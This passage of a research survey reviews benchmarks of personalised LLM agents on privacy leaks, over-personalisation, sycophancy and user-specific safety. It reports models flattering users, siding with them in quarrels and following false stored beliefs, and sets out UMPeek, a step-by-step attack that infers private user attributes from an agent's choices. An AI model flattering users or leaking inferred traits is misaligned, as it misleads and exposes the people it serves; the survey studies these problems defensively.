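Another kind of leak requires no disclosure in words. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, consider an outsider, such as a service provider, who deals with the user's agent but can't see its memory or profile. Their attack, UMPeek, infers the user's attributes from the agent's choices:

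1. The attacker asks for a restaurant recommendation without mentioning diet. If the agent avoids places that mostly serve meat, the attacker forms the hypothesis that the user is vegetarian.
2. The attacker repeats the request to see whether the agent makes the same choice again.
3. The attacker changes the task, for instance by asking the agent to arrange catering, and again leaves the diet open.
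4. The attacker accepts the hypothesis only if the agent's choices support it sufficiently and none contradicts it.

UMPeek is an attack that recovers user information through ordinary-looking requests that never ask what the agent remembers. Across four benchmarks, its recovery score was more than six times that of the strongest of seven other attacks, though this ratio doesn't indicate how much of a user's profile an attacker would learn. The attack also worked on three commercial-style memory services and on OpenClaw, a personal agent.

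Only some of these inferences violate contextual integrity. A caterer has to know that Maya is vegetarian, but it would be a leak if the caterer could also infer from her agent's requests for quiet rooms and alcohol-free menus that she takes medication for anxiety. A judge that searched the agent's messages for stated private facts would miss this leak.

This kind of leak is hard to stop because personalisation depends on the agent's choices reflecting the user. Li and colleagues found that defences applied to individual replies left much of the information recoverable. Stronger controls that considered the whole exchange reduced recovery but made the agent less successful at personalised tasks.

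### Keeping private values out of reach

A memory system can reduce the number of facts that an agent can leak. In *What to Remember, What to Reveal*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2026) propose SP-Mem, which keeps exact private values, such as an email address or a bank balance, in a protected store. The memory that the agent normally searches contains only masked or less precise versions. SP-Mem restores an exact value only when the task needs it and the user consents.

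To test it, the researchers wrote 5,400 requests for 100 invented users. Some requests need only preferences, some need private information and some need both. Where private information is necessary, the user either allows or refuses its use. Unlike CIMemories, this accounts for users who refuse a disclosure that most people would consider normal.

On requests that needed only preferences, a model given the full conversation history exposed an exact private value in 16.00% of its replies, compared with 0.33% for SP-Mem. When users refused permission, SP-Mem's rate was about 1.2%.

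However, the metric favours SP-Mem because it counts only exact values, which the system's searchable memory is designed not to contain. A reply that mentioned "a chronic illness" instead of naming the disease would pass, as would a set of vague details that together identify the user. The user is also often the only person who reads the reply. If Maya asks for a dinner suggestion and sees her own address in the answer, the reply is clumsy, but it violates her privacy only if someone else sees it.

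Wang and colleagues also measured whether SP-Mem asks permission when it should. It never asked needlessly, with a precision of 1.00 for all four models tested. Its recall was between 0.84 and 0.92, so it failed to ask in some tasks that needed private information. Recall doesn't show whether the agent then used the information without permission or made the opposite error of doing without it.

The reduced access sometimes made replies less useful. On tasks where SP-Mem could use everything it needed, an LLM judge compared its replies with those of a model that had the full history. With GPT-5.2, SP-Mem won or tied on task completion in 65% of comparisons, but with the smaller Qwen3-14B it did so in only 45%.

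*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep private information from the company that runs the agent. A small model on the user's device finds private text and replaces it with placeholders before anything goes to the cloud. An email address, for example, becomes a placeholder that contains only the type of information and a number. The cloud system stores and uses the placeholder, and the device puts the real address back into the reply.

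One benchmark contains over 155,000 pieces of private text from 200 invented users. The best detector achieved an F1 score of 86.0% on the test set, against 78.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it had the advantage of training on other users from the same benchmark. It would still miss some private text.

The form of the replacement strongly affected how useful the memory remained. These are the shares of questions about the user that Mem0 answered correctly:

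| Treatment of private text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No protection | 68.6% |
| Asterisks, never restored | 26.8% |
| Placeholders without a type | 63.9% |
| Placeholders with a type | 67.9% |

Most of the loss from crude masking was therefore avoidable, but the result depends on the detector. When GPT-5.2 chose what to replace, accuracy with typed placeholders fell to 32.2%.

Leakage scores from these benchmarks can't be ranked against one another, because they differ both in what they count and in who should not receive the information:

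| Benchmark | Unit | Whom the information should not reach |
|---|---|---|
| PrivacyBench | Conversation | A person with no right to the secret |
| CIMemories | Attribute | The recipient of a message |
| MemJoin | Case with one sensitive relation | The recipient of a task's result |
| SP-Mem's benchmark | Reply | Anyone, if the task doesn't need the value or the user refuses |
| MemPrivacy's benchmark | Piece of private text | The cloud provider |

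A system that protects Maya's information from one of these recipients may reveal it to another. MemPrivacy could hide the name of her medication from the cloud provider by replacing it with a placeholder. But if the cloud model put that placeholder in her dinner invitation, her device would restore the name before the invitation went out to her colleagues.

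## Over-personalisation: irrelevant detail, narrower choices and flattery

An agent can misuse what it knows about Maya even when she is the only person who reads the reply. If she asks how inflation works, it may bring up her anxiety medication. If she asks for ideas for a team outing, it may suggest only vegetarian cooking classes. If she describes a quarrel with a colleague, it may tell her she was right because it has inferred from its records that she likes reassurance.

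### PRISK: one set of questions, four conditions

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures irrelevant detail, narrowing and flattery with a test framework called PRISK. Each of 13 models answered questions under four conditions: with no user information, with a profile, with retrieved memories, and with both. The profile covers ten attributes, such as age, profession, health, emotional state and a stated preference. The memories are invented conversations that are close to the question's topic but don't help answer it. For a question about the causes of the French Revolution, the memory might be that the user once visited Paris and enjoyed the food.

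These are the averages over the 13 models, on scales where 100 is best:

| Measure | No user information | Profile | Memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from irrelevant detail | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Useful-item recall | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Freedom from sycophancy | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

The paper's abstract reports "average degradation" of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. These are drops in points between the first and last columns, not percentages of the starting scores.

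The profile caused most of the harm, but the comparison with memory is uneven because the model received the profile with every question. In the memory condition, a routing step first used the question to determine whether to search the memories, and the model received no user information when there was no search. Memory's small effect on irrelevant detail may therefore reflect good routing rather than a risk specific to profiles.

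The models differed widely. The table shows the effect of adding a profile alone:

| Model | Freedom from irrelevant detail, with profile | Useful-item recall, before → after | Freedom from sycophancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.3 | 86.5 → 46.9 | 99.5 → 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 87.4 → 34.2 | 76.2 → 10.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 83.0 → 35.1 | 52.1 → 6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.5 | 86.2 → 40.1 | 49.0 → 1.2 |
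| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 47.6 | 84.1 → 49.5 | 99.8 → 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8 | 77.8 → 47.1 | 99.8 → 59.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 | 71.3 → 37.0 | 55.1 → 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1 | 78.9 → 36.4 | 99.5 → 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.5 | 80.0 → 40.6 | 99.8 → 40.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.8 | 83.5 → 45.1 | 99.3 → 26.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5 | 78.7 → 49.8 | 100 → 36.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.0 | 81.6 → 52.9 | 100 → 34.3 |
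| Qwen3-32B | 60.0 | 77.8 → 50.4 | 100 → 46.5 |

(One passage of the paper attributes the fall from 55.1 to 0.9 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the full results give those figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

GPT-5.4 rarely mentioned the profile when it was irrelevant, but its recall fell by more than half and its sycophancy score fell almost to the bottom of the scale. An evaluator who only checked its replies for irrelevant personal remarks would have wrongly concluded that the profile had little effect.

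### Irrelevant detail

To score irrelevant detail, an LLM judge rates each reply from 1 (full of needless references to the user) to 5 (none), and a formula converts the rating to a percentage:

score = (rating − 1) / 4 × 100

A model without a profile scores about 100 because it has nothing to inject, so the average fall from 99.9 to 50.9 doesn't mean the models lost half of some ability. A generic agent will always score best on this measure, just as an agent that shares nothing always has a leakage rate of zero. It is more informative to compare models that have the same profile, and to pair the score with a test of whether the agent uses the profile when it should.

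The judge's rating covers remarks that differ widely in seriousness. When a retired police officer asked Claude Haiku 4.5 about the difference between GDP and GNP, the model defined both correctly, then compared GDP to a city's crime statistics. A student who asked the same model what a balance sheet shows got a correct explanation, followed by a note about her new baby, money worries and lack of sleep. The crime comparison was merely unnecessary, but the personal note could comfort or upset the student, who hadn't asked for it. Adding a profile had a modest effect on correctness, lowering accuracy on three standard question sets by up to 4.3%. PERG measures the same kind of loss for style preferences.

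Memory systems do worse when nothing stops them from searching. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, wrote 1,700 questions for 20 users with long conversation histories. Some questions have nothing to do with the user's interests. Others are bait, meaning that they look related to something the agent knows but aren't about the user. A further set tests repetition. The agent answers different questions about the same interest, and the score is 1 minus the average similarity of its replies. These are some of the scores for GPT-4o-mini, again with 100 as the best:

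| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Bait | Repetition | User's false facts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| Simple search of past chats | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 38.6 | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 44.4 | 46.3 |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 54.7 | 39.2 | 41.9 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 37.8 | 40.5 |

Across six models, adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1% of its starting value.

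Hu and colleagues trace much of this to memory systems that return something even when nothing stored is relevant, and to models that then give each word fragment of memory more than twice as much attention as each fragment of the question. Attention is the weight a model puts on earlier text when it produces the next word. A high weight suggests influence but doesn't prove it. A stricter similarity filter would remove some of the unrelated memories, but it wouldn't help with bait, where the retrieved memories closely resembled the question.

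A system can over-personalise even when its memory is poor. Mem0 over-personalised more than the simple search, yet it answered only 6.1% of questions correctly on a separate test of recall, against 48.7% for the simple search. Without Mem0, the results might suggest that over-personalisation comes with good memory, since the two elaborate systems at the bottom of the table also summarise the user most thoroughly.

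In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models a list of memories, ten on average, and a question from another area of the user's life. A case counted as a failure if the memories clearly distorted the reply. The median failure rate across the models was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3. Memories of school and other formative experiences intruded most often on questions about health. When the researchers replaced the memories with random ones from other cases, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their former level, so the models weren't simply repeating whatever was on the list.

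Two features of the design raise the 53%. First, each model answered each case three times, and one bad reply was enough to fail the case. A model that fails 53% of cases under this rule could have an average failure rate per reply anywhere from about 22% to 53%, depending on how consistently it fails the same cases. Second, the benchmark consists of combinations of memory and question that a search program found by looking for ones that made models fail. The figures are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often an ordinary user would see the problem.

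### Deciding how much a preference should count

A preference can be irrelevant to a request, be one consideration among several, or settle the matter. Maya's diet should play no part when she asks for train times, some part when she plans an outing for the team, and a decisive part when she wants dinner for herself. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, call these cases "ignore", "support" and "dominate". Their benchmark, RPEval, classifies an error by comparing the role the preference should have had with the role the model gave it:

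| Role the model gave it | Should be ignored | Should support | Should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Correct | Under-personalisation | Under-personalisation |
| Supported | Redundant information | Correct | Redundant information |
| Dominated | Filter bubble | Filter bubble | Correct |

This is more precise than a single over-personalisation score, because adding a few needless vegetarian options is a different fault from offering only vegetarian options.

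When the right choice was to ignore a preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small Qwen2.5-7B 6%, although they were instructed to consider whether the preference applied. With three to eight irrelevant preferences on the list, people ignored all of them in 75% of cases, while no model did so in more than 12%.

Feng and colleagues describe an inverse scaling effect, in which more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from only four models and the smallest had the lowest score. Other results don't show a consistent pattern either. In PRISK, the largest Qwen3 model injected less irrelevant detail than the smallest, but Gemini 2.5 Pro injected far more than the lighter Flash. PersistBench also found no reliable effect of size.

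As a remedy, Feng and colleagues propose that the model reason about why the user worded the request as they did. With i for what the user wants, m for the memory and q for the request,

P(i | m, q) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

The last term is the probability that the user wants something, given the memory. The term before it is the probability that someone who wanted it would make this request. For example, a user who likes music with a strong beat might ask for audio to help with sleep. The memory makes beat-heavy music likely in general, but someone who wanted it would be unlikely to ask for help falling asleep, so the product is small and the model should set the preference aside. The method raised accuracy on RPEval by about 35% and corrected nearly 80% of a set of known failures from a commercial assistant. Testing on failures alone doesn't measure whether the method makes good replies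 worse.

The preferences in *BenchPreS* concern manner, such as humour, emoji or a nickname. One model opened a loan application by greeting the bank officer as "Financial Wizard". The table gives the share of unsuitable preferences that each model applied, then the share of suitable ones:

| Model | Misapplication rate | Appropriate application rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 46.4 |
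| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.5% | 49.8% | 11.3 |

Mistral-7B had the lowest misapplication rate of the ten models tested, but only because it applied few preferences of any kind. This fits the paper's finding that models that follow preferences more strongly also misuse them more. However, the top four models in this table applied suitable preferences at almost the same rate, while their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%. A model can evidently misapply far fewer preferences while still applying nearly as many suitable ones.

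### Narrower choices

A reply can be entirely relevant and still leave out things the user would have wanted to know. Suppose Maya asks for team outing ideas, and 10 possible ideas would be useful to her (the numbers here are invented). A generic reply lists 12 ideas, of which 8 are useful, while a personalised reply lists 6, of which 5 are useful.

| | Generic reply | Personalised reply |
|---|---|---|
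| Precision (useful ideas / ideas listed) | 8/12 = 67% | 5/6 = 83% |
| Recall (useful ideas listed / all useful ideas) | 8/10 = 80% | 5/10 = 50% |

Less of the personalised list wastes the user's time, but it omits five ideas she would have liked. This shorter list is better if she needs to book something in the next ten minutes, but the longer one is probably better if she is choosing a career.

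PRISK measures useful-item recall. Wang and colleagues combined 100 open-ended requests for advice with 50 invented users and pooled all the options that came up for each request. A language model then marked which options would be useful to each user. They also compute coverage, the share of the pool that a reply mentions, and relative coverage, the number of options in the personalised reply divided by the number in the generic one. In Maya's case, relative coverage is 6/12, or 0.5. If the pool contains 20 options, coverage falls from 60% to 30%.

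PRISK has no measure of precision, so it would record only the loss in this example. One of its published cases shows how much this omission can matter. In that case, 34 of the 39 options in the pool counted as useful to the user. Gemini 2.5 Flash offered 12 options and had a recall of 29%, which means that 10 of the 12 were useful. The generic reply had 16 options, so its recall couldn't have been higher than 47%. Few people want a list of 34 suggestions, so low recall alone isn't evidence that the reply served the user badly.

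A pattern in what goes missing is more worrying. The attribute exclusion rate compares two groups of users:

attribute exclusion rate = share of users with the attribute for whom an option was useful but missing − the same share among all other users

In a case study of a question about ways to earn extra income, Wang and colleagues compared how often each of 42 options appeared for different groups. Users aged 22 or under tended to get online surveys and small digital tasks, women tended to get handicrafts, and people in poor health got fewer suggestions of better-paid work such as consulting. If consulting is a useful option but is missing from the answers for 60% of users in poor health and 20% of other users (invented figures), the difference in omission rates is 40 percentage points.

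Wang and colleagues interpret a high rate as a sign that the attribute causes the exclusion. But their invented users differ in many attributes at once, and younger users also tend to have less education, so another attribute could be the cause. With 42 options and several attributes to compare, some differences will also look significant by chance. The rate can also miss exclusions if the model that marks useful options reflects the same stereotype. For example, if it marks consulting as not useful for someone who is ill, leaving consulting out no longer counts as an omission. Changing one attribute at a time and keeping the list of useful options fixed would avoid most of these problems.

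Narrowing can also build up over many conversations, when an agent gives much the same answer whenever a subject comes up. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, test this with preferences from 1,000 real conversations with chatbots. Each test question belongs to the same category as the preference but to a different situation. For instance, a user who likes to write one kind of program in Python might ask which language to use for another kind. A model answers each question ten times, and a judge groups answers that amount to the same thing. One score is the number of groups. The other is entropy, which also reflects how evenly the answers are spread:

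H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of answers in group j. If ten replies to Maya's request for an outing are split evenly among five activities, the entropy is 2.32. If eight suggest a cooking class and two a food market, it is 0.72. If all ten suggest a cooking class, it is 0.

Averaged over six models and five memory systems, entropy was 34.7% lower with a memory system than when the model read the user's full history. All ten answers were essentially the same in about 34% of cases with a memory system, compared with 9.5% with the full history and 6% with no user information. The effect was largest in the newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, whose answers fell into an average of 3.67 groups without memory and 2.16 with Mem0.

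The full history hardly reduced variety at all, even though it contains the same preference. Tan and colleagues conclude that the processing of memories plays an important part. A memory system turns one remark among dozens of conversations into a short note and puts it next to the question, which makes it hard to overlook. But variety may have held up with the full history partly because the model overlooked the preference, which wouldn't always be desirable. The losses were also largest when the user had few other conversations on record, so new users may be most at risk.

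### Flattery

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. A model shows agreement sycophancy when it approves of the user excessively, and perspective sycophancy when it excessively adopts the user's point of view, for example by explaining a tax policy from the political side the user favours.

Unlike most work on the subject, their study used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students took their everyday questions to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, about 90 questions each. The researchers then gave five models this material and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. All ten came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. The changes in this table are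 in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

Knowledge of the user explains only part of this. Conversations from an unrelated, artificial collection also raised the rate, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. A long context may therefore be enough to make some models more agreeable. How well a model understood the participant's personality made no significant difference. The memory profile also came with an instruction to personalise, which Jain and colleagues suggest may matter more than the profile's contents. An evaluator could test this by giving the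 model the same instruction with an empty profile.

The results for perspective sycophancy were different. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their own views. Adding their conversations didn't change the ratings overall. But when a model could guess a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when it couldn't guess them at all. A test with politically neutral histories would therefore miss this kind of flattery.

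PRISK uses more extreme material, with invented users who state strong opinions. Each question then asks for a balanced assessment of something the user likes or dislikes. When told that a user found German Idealism deliberately obscure, GPT-5.4 assessed the philosopher Hegel "from a pragmatic point of view" and wrote that he often turns insight into fog. When Wang and colleagues reversed the users' stated preferences, 94.8% of the replies switched sides, which is strong evidence that the preferences caused the verdicts.

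The point of view in that reply was at least explicit, so the reader could allow for it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for a professor who dislikes the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, it called Feyerabend a "gadfly" and a "provocateur" without mentioning the professor's opinion. Leaving that opinion unmentioned is more harmful, because the user may mistake the answer for an independent judgement that confirms their own.

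Claude Sonnet 4.6 started at only 49.0 on PRISK's sycophancy score with no user information, although a model can't lean towards an opinion it has never seen. The score must therefore also reflect something else, perhaps ordinary variation between replies. This makes the size of the fall weaker evidence of flattery for models that start this low than for those that start near 100.

Flattery can also lead an agent to get facts wrong. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stored mistaken beliefs in an agent's memory, such as a user's recollection from school that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. It later asked a neutral question on the subject that didn't repeat the mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of these questions correctly without memory, and between 56.3% and 63.4% with memory, depending on which of seven memory systems it used. Its sycophancy rate,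 the share of answers that wrongly followed the memory, rose from 18.7% to between 32.0% and 42.7%.

Some of the benchmark's highest sycophancy rates occur because the model never received the evidence it needed. In one task, the history contains both the user's favourite product and evidence that a different product is better. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the system LightMem passed on only the user's preference in 89% of cases, and the model got every one of those wrong. A-Mem always passed on both the preference and the evidence, but the model still answered only 25.9% of cases correctly, which is a failure of judgement. Evaluators need to record what the model received before counting an answer as flattery.

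In PersistBench, the median failure rate for sycophancy was 97.8%, and three models failed every case. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 59%. The rule about three replies inflates these figures less than those for irrelevant detail, because a model with a failure rate of 97.8% must fail on at least 72% of single replies. But these cases also came from a search for ones that make models fail, and the much lower rates among Jain and colleagues' students are probably nearer to everyday experience.

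### Do users want it?

People often like replies that these benchmarks mark down. Jain and colleagues accept that adopting the user's perspective can help in personal advice, though not in political explanation. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about tone: responding to someone's low mood is out of place in a definition of GDP but may be what a companion or mental health service is for. They also asked annotators to rate how useful the PRISK replies were, from 1 to 5:

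| Type of question | No user information | Profile | Memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant detail | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Narrower choices | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Sycophancy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

Annotators found replies with supposedly irrelevant detail slightly more useful than generic ones. Adding a profile cut the average sycophancy score from 86.9 to 30.9 and slightly raised perceived usefulness. Recall of useful options fell by half, but usefulness dropped by only 0.3 points.

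This objection to the metric is fair for irrelevant detail. The reader can see the remark about crime statistics and decide whether it is annoying, and if people don't mind it, a developer has little reason to sacrifice anything else to remove it. Sensitive details are an exception, since one unwelcome mention of an illness may matter more than many harmless remarks about someone's job.

The ratings are much weaker evidence that narrowing and flattery are harmless. Someone who reads a list of six good ideas can't see the five that are missing, so a high rating is no evidence that the omissions don't matter. Flattery is dangerous because people enjoy it. Someone who is told they were right in a quarrel will probably rate the advice highly and may then fail to apologise. The annotators were also not the people in the profiles, and the differences between conditions are small. A better test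 would show users both the personalised and the generic reply and ask which they would rather have received, or ask them again after they had acted on the advice.

### What a reminder can fix

The cheapest remedy is to ask the model to think before it uses the information. Wang and colleagues had five models first reason about whether the profile and memories were really necessary for the question, and then answer. Raw gains are hard to compare because the models started from different levels. The table instead gives the share of the loss that the reminder recovered, calculated from the published scores with no user information, with both sources, and with both sources plus the reminder:

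| Model | Irrelevant detail | Narrower choices | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 13% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 16% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 93% | 12% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 20% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 29% | 38% |

The reminder removed most of the irrelevant detail in four of the five models but did little to reduce narrowing. Results for sycophancy were mixed, and Claude Haiku's 81% is less impressive than it looks because the model's score was only 52.1 before it received any user information.

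Narrowed choices are harder for a model to correct than a needless remark, which it can simply delete. The missing options aren't in the draft, so the model would have to come up with the ones that the profile had led it to leave out. *MemBubble* is consistent with this. An instruction to give diverse answers had little effect on GPT-5.6 Luna, and raising the randomness of another model's word choice didn't close the gap either.

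Reminders also worked well for the preferences about manner in *BenchPreS*. An instruction to apply only suitable preferences cut Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication rate from 86.5% to 12.8%, while its appropriate application rate fell by only 3.8 percentage points. GPT-5.2's misapplication rate fell from 41.0% to 21.5%. *BenchPreS* included only cases where the right decision was clear, such as not joking with a tax inspector, so the models needed a reminder to check whether a preference was suitable more than they needed fine judgement.

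Caution does more harm when the decision is harder. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. With the full history, its accuracy on conflicts between memory and evidence rose by 31.6 points, but its accuracy on tasks that called for personalisation fell by 13 to 21 points across the settings tested. Asking "Are you sure?" after the answer lowered accuracy by an average of 10 to 28 points. The question gave the model no new reason to doubt the memory, and may have pushed it to change or defend its answer at random.

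Withholding memories from the model has the same drawback. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the model only the memories that resembled the question. With a strict threshold, irrelevant intrusions fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the failure rate on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%. Using a second model to choose the relevant memories harmed useful recall less but left sycophancy almost unchanged. This makes sense, because a user's opinion of Hegel is relevant to a question about Hegel but shouldn't decide the answer. Sorting memories under headings, as in the structured memory tested by Hannoon and colleagues, would probably have the same problem.

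Changing the order of the agent's steps may be a more promising way to prevent narrowing than giving it a reminder. The agent could list outings without using Maya's profile, remove only those that break a hard constraint, and then rank the rest by her tastes. She would still see the cooking class at the top, with the other ideas below it.

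## Safety and equal treatment when the answer depends on the user

Although a profile can lead an agent to flatter its user, an agent that knows nothing about the user can give dangerous advice. *PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks what to do about a headache. An over-the-counter painkiller is a reasonable suggestion for most healthy adults, but it could seriously harm someone who takes blood thinners or has poor kidney function. A safety filter that checks only the reply can't distinguish these cases, because the wording itself is harmless.

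Two of the risk metrics listed by Xu and colleagues address this problem. The safety rate is the share of an agent's decisions that are safe for the particular user:

safety rate = decisions that are safe for this user / all decisions

Risk sensitivity is how well the agent recognises a hazard in the user's circumstances and responds to it, for example with a warning, a safer alternative or advice to see a professional. Evaluators usually grade it on a scale.

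Suppose a test contains 50 requests, and each comes from two users, one for whom helping is safe and one for whom it is dangerous. An agent that ignores user profiles makes the same decision for both, so it is right about exactly one user in each pair and its accuracy is 50%. If it refused every request, its safety rate could still be 100%, so evaluators also need to report how often it refuses users it could safely help.

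### What background information adds

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun et al., 2025) introduces PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios about health, money, relationships and other sensitive matters. Half come from Reddit posts and half are synthetic. In one scenario, a user asks whether it is selfish to sometimes want everything to stop. A comforting reply may suit a 27-year-old joking about stress at work, but it could be disastrous for a 19-year-old considering suicide.

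Six models answered with and without a user profile of up to ten attributes. GPT-4o, which always saw the full profile, graded each reply from 1 (highly unsafe) to 5 on risk sensitivity, emotional empathy and fit with the user's circumstances. The average of the three grades rose from 2.79 without the profile to 4.00 with it.

This gain overstates how much danger the profile prevented, because only one of the three grades mainly measures danger. A model can hardly tailor its reply to a profile it can't see, so part of the gain is almost automatic. The models are also old, and most are small.

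In a further test on 1,000 scenarios, the researchers revealed one attribute at a time:

| Attribute revealed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Gender | 3.33 |
| Age | 3.43 |
| Profession | 3.43 |
| Physical health | 3.50 |
| Economic situation | 3.50 |
| Education | 3.53 |
| Marital status | 3.67 |
| History of self-harm | 3.83 |
| Emotional state | 3.90 |
| Mental health | 3.97 |

These averages depend on the mix of questions, so physical health would probably rank much higher in a test about medicines. In a small experiment with 50 scenarios, choosing the best three attributes for each scenario worked better than always using the top three from this table.

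An agent therefore has to choose which questions to ask. The researchers' own system, RAISE, first checks whether the agent has enough information to answer safely. If it doesn't, RAISE chooses the next question from sequences that worked well for similar requests. This increased the average score from 2.86 to 3.77 with 2.7 questions per user. Most of the gain came from the check, which raised the score to 3.56 without the planned sequences.

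Most models don't ask about the user unless prompted. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed eight models 584 real photographs with questions whose safe answer depended on a hidden user profile. One involved baklava and a user who may have a nut allergy. The models answered directly in 86–99% of cases, and without the profile none had an average score above 2.6 out of 5 in any of the 12 subject areas. The mood of the picture affected their caution more than that of the text, so a cheerful photograph could make a model less responsive to a worrying question.

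Because Sun and colleagues gave every scenario a high-risk profile, their results don't show how often asking the user a question would be unnecessary. Most people who ask about baklava have no nut allergy. An agent could often skip the question and say that baklava contains nuts and people allergic to them shouldn't eat it.

### Why a uniform filter misses dangerous requests

PSG-Agent is a guardrail, a system that checks what an agent is about to do and can block it. It extracts a profile from the user's past chats and uses it to write safety rules for that user and the current request. It then checks the agent's plan, tool use and final reply against those rules.

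Wu, Guo and colleagues tested it on about 2,900 requests where the right decision to allow or refuse depends on the profile. GPT-4o wrote most of them, using 132 handwritten examples as a guide. Four experts checked a sample of 200 and rated the decision as high quality in 86% of cases. In the table, recall is the share of dangerous requests that a system refused, and precision is the share of its refusals that were correct.

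| System | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGrail (writes safety rules for each task) | 53.3% | 17.8% | 55.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (filters generally harmful content) | 58.3% | 15.3% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o, request only | 61.9% | 24.8% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o, request and chat history | 61.7% | 24.6% | 87.4% |
| PSG-Agent | 79.7% | 61.6% | 93.9% |

These figures imply that about 48% of the requests were dangerous, so a system that allowed everything would be about 52% accurate. The two uniform guardrails did little better than that. Giving GPT-4o the chat history made no difference, although the history contained clues to the profile. This resembles the gap between knowing a preference and acting on it.

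PSG-Agent still missed 38% of the dangerous requests. In a separate evaluation, LLM judges rated its replies and actions as safe in 91.2% of cases. These results may be compatible, because PSG-Agent can also allow a request with safeguards, and a judge may rate the resulting reply as safe.

Its profiles were most accurate on health and psychological conditions, at 89%, but only 61% accurate on personality and emotional state. This is a serious weakness because emotional state was one of the most useful attributes in PENGUIN. Real conversations may also be harder to interpret than the test chats, which GPT-4o wrote to reflect the profiles.

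### Visible hazards and personal memory

An agent can recognise some dangers only by combining what it sees with what it remembers. If a home camera shows that someone has fallen, the right help may depend on a medical condition that isn't visible. *PReMind* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with edited scenes of hazards and invented memories about the people, pets and belongings in them. The memories also include facts about people who look similar, so the agent has to identify the right person.

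In 140 cases, the agent has to both deal with a visible hazard and use a personal fact. It achieves joint success only if it responds adequately to the hazard, gives no advice likely to kill or seriously injure someone, uses the decisive fact, and doesn't use a fact about the wrong person.

The first two columns below come from the larger main test, and the last two from the 140 combined cases. All figures are percentages.

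| Model | Adequate response to an urgent hazard | Used the right personal fact | Joint success, model decides whether to check memory | Joint success, memory supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.8 | 55.6 | 32.4 | 52.9 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 98.4 | 39.5 | 12.9 | 76.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 87.8 | 13.1 | 5.0 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 34.4 | 41.7 | 12.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B after PReMind training | 56.9 | 58.5 | 28.6 | 35.3 |

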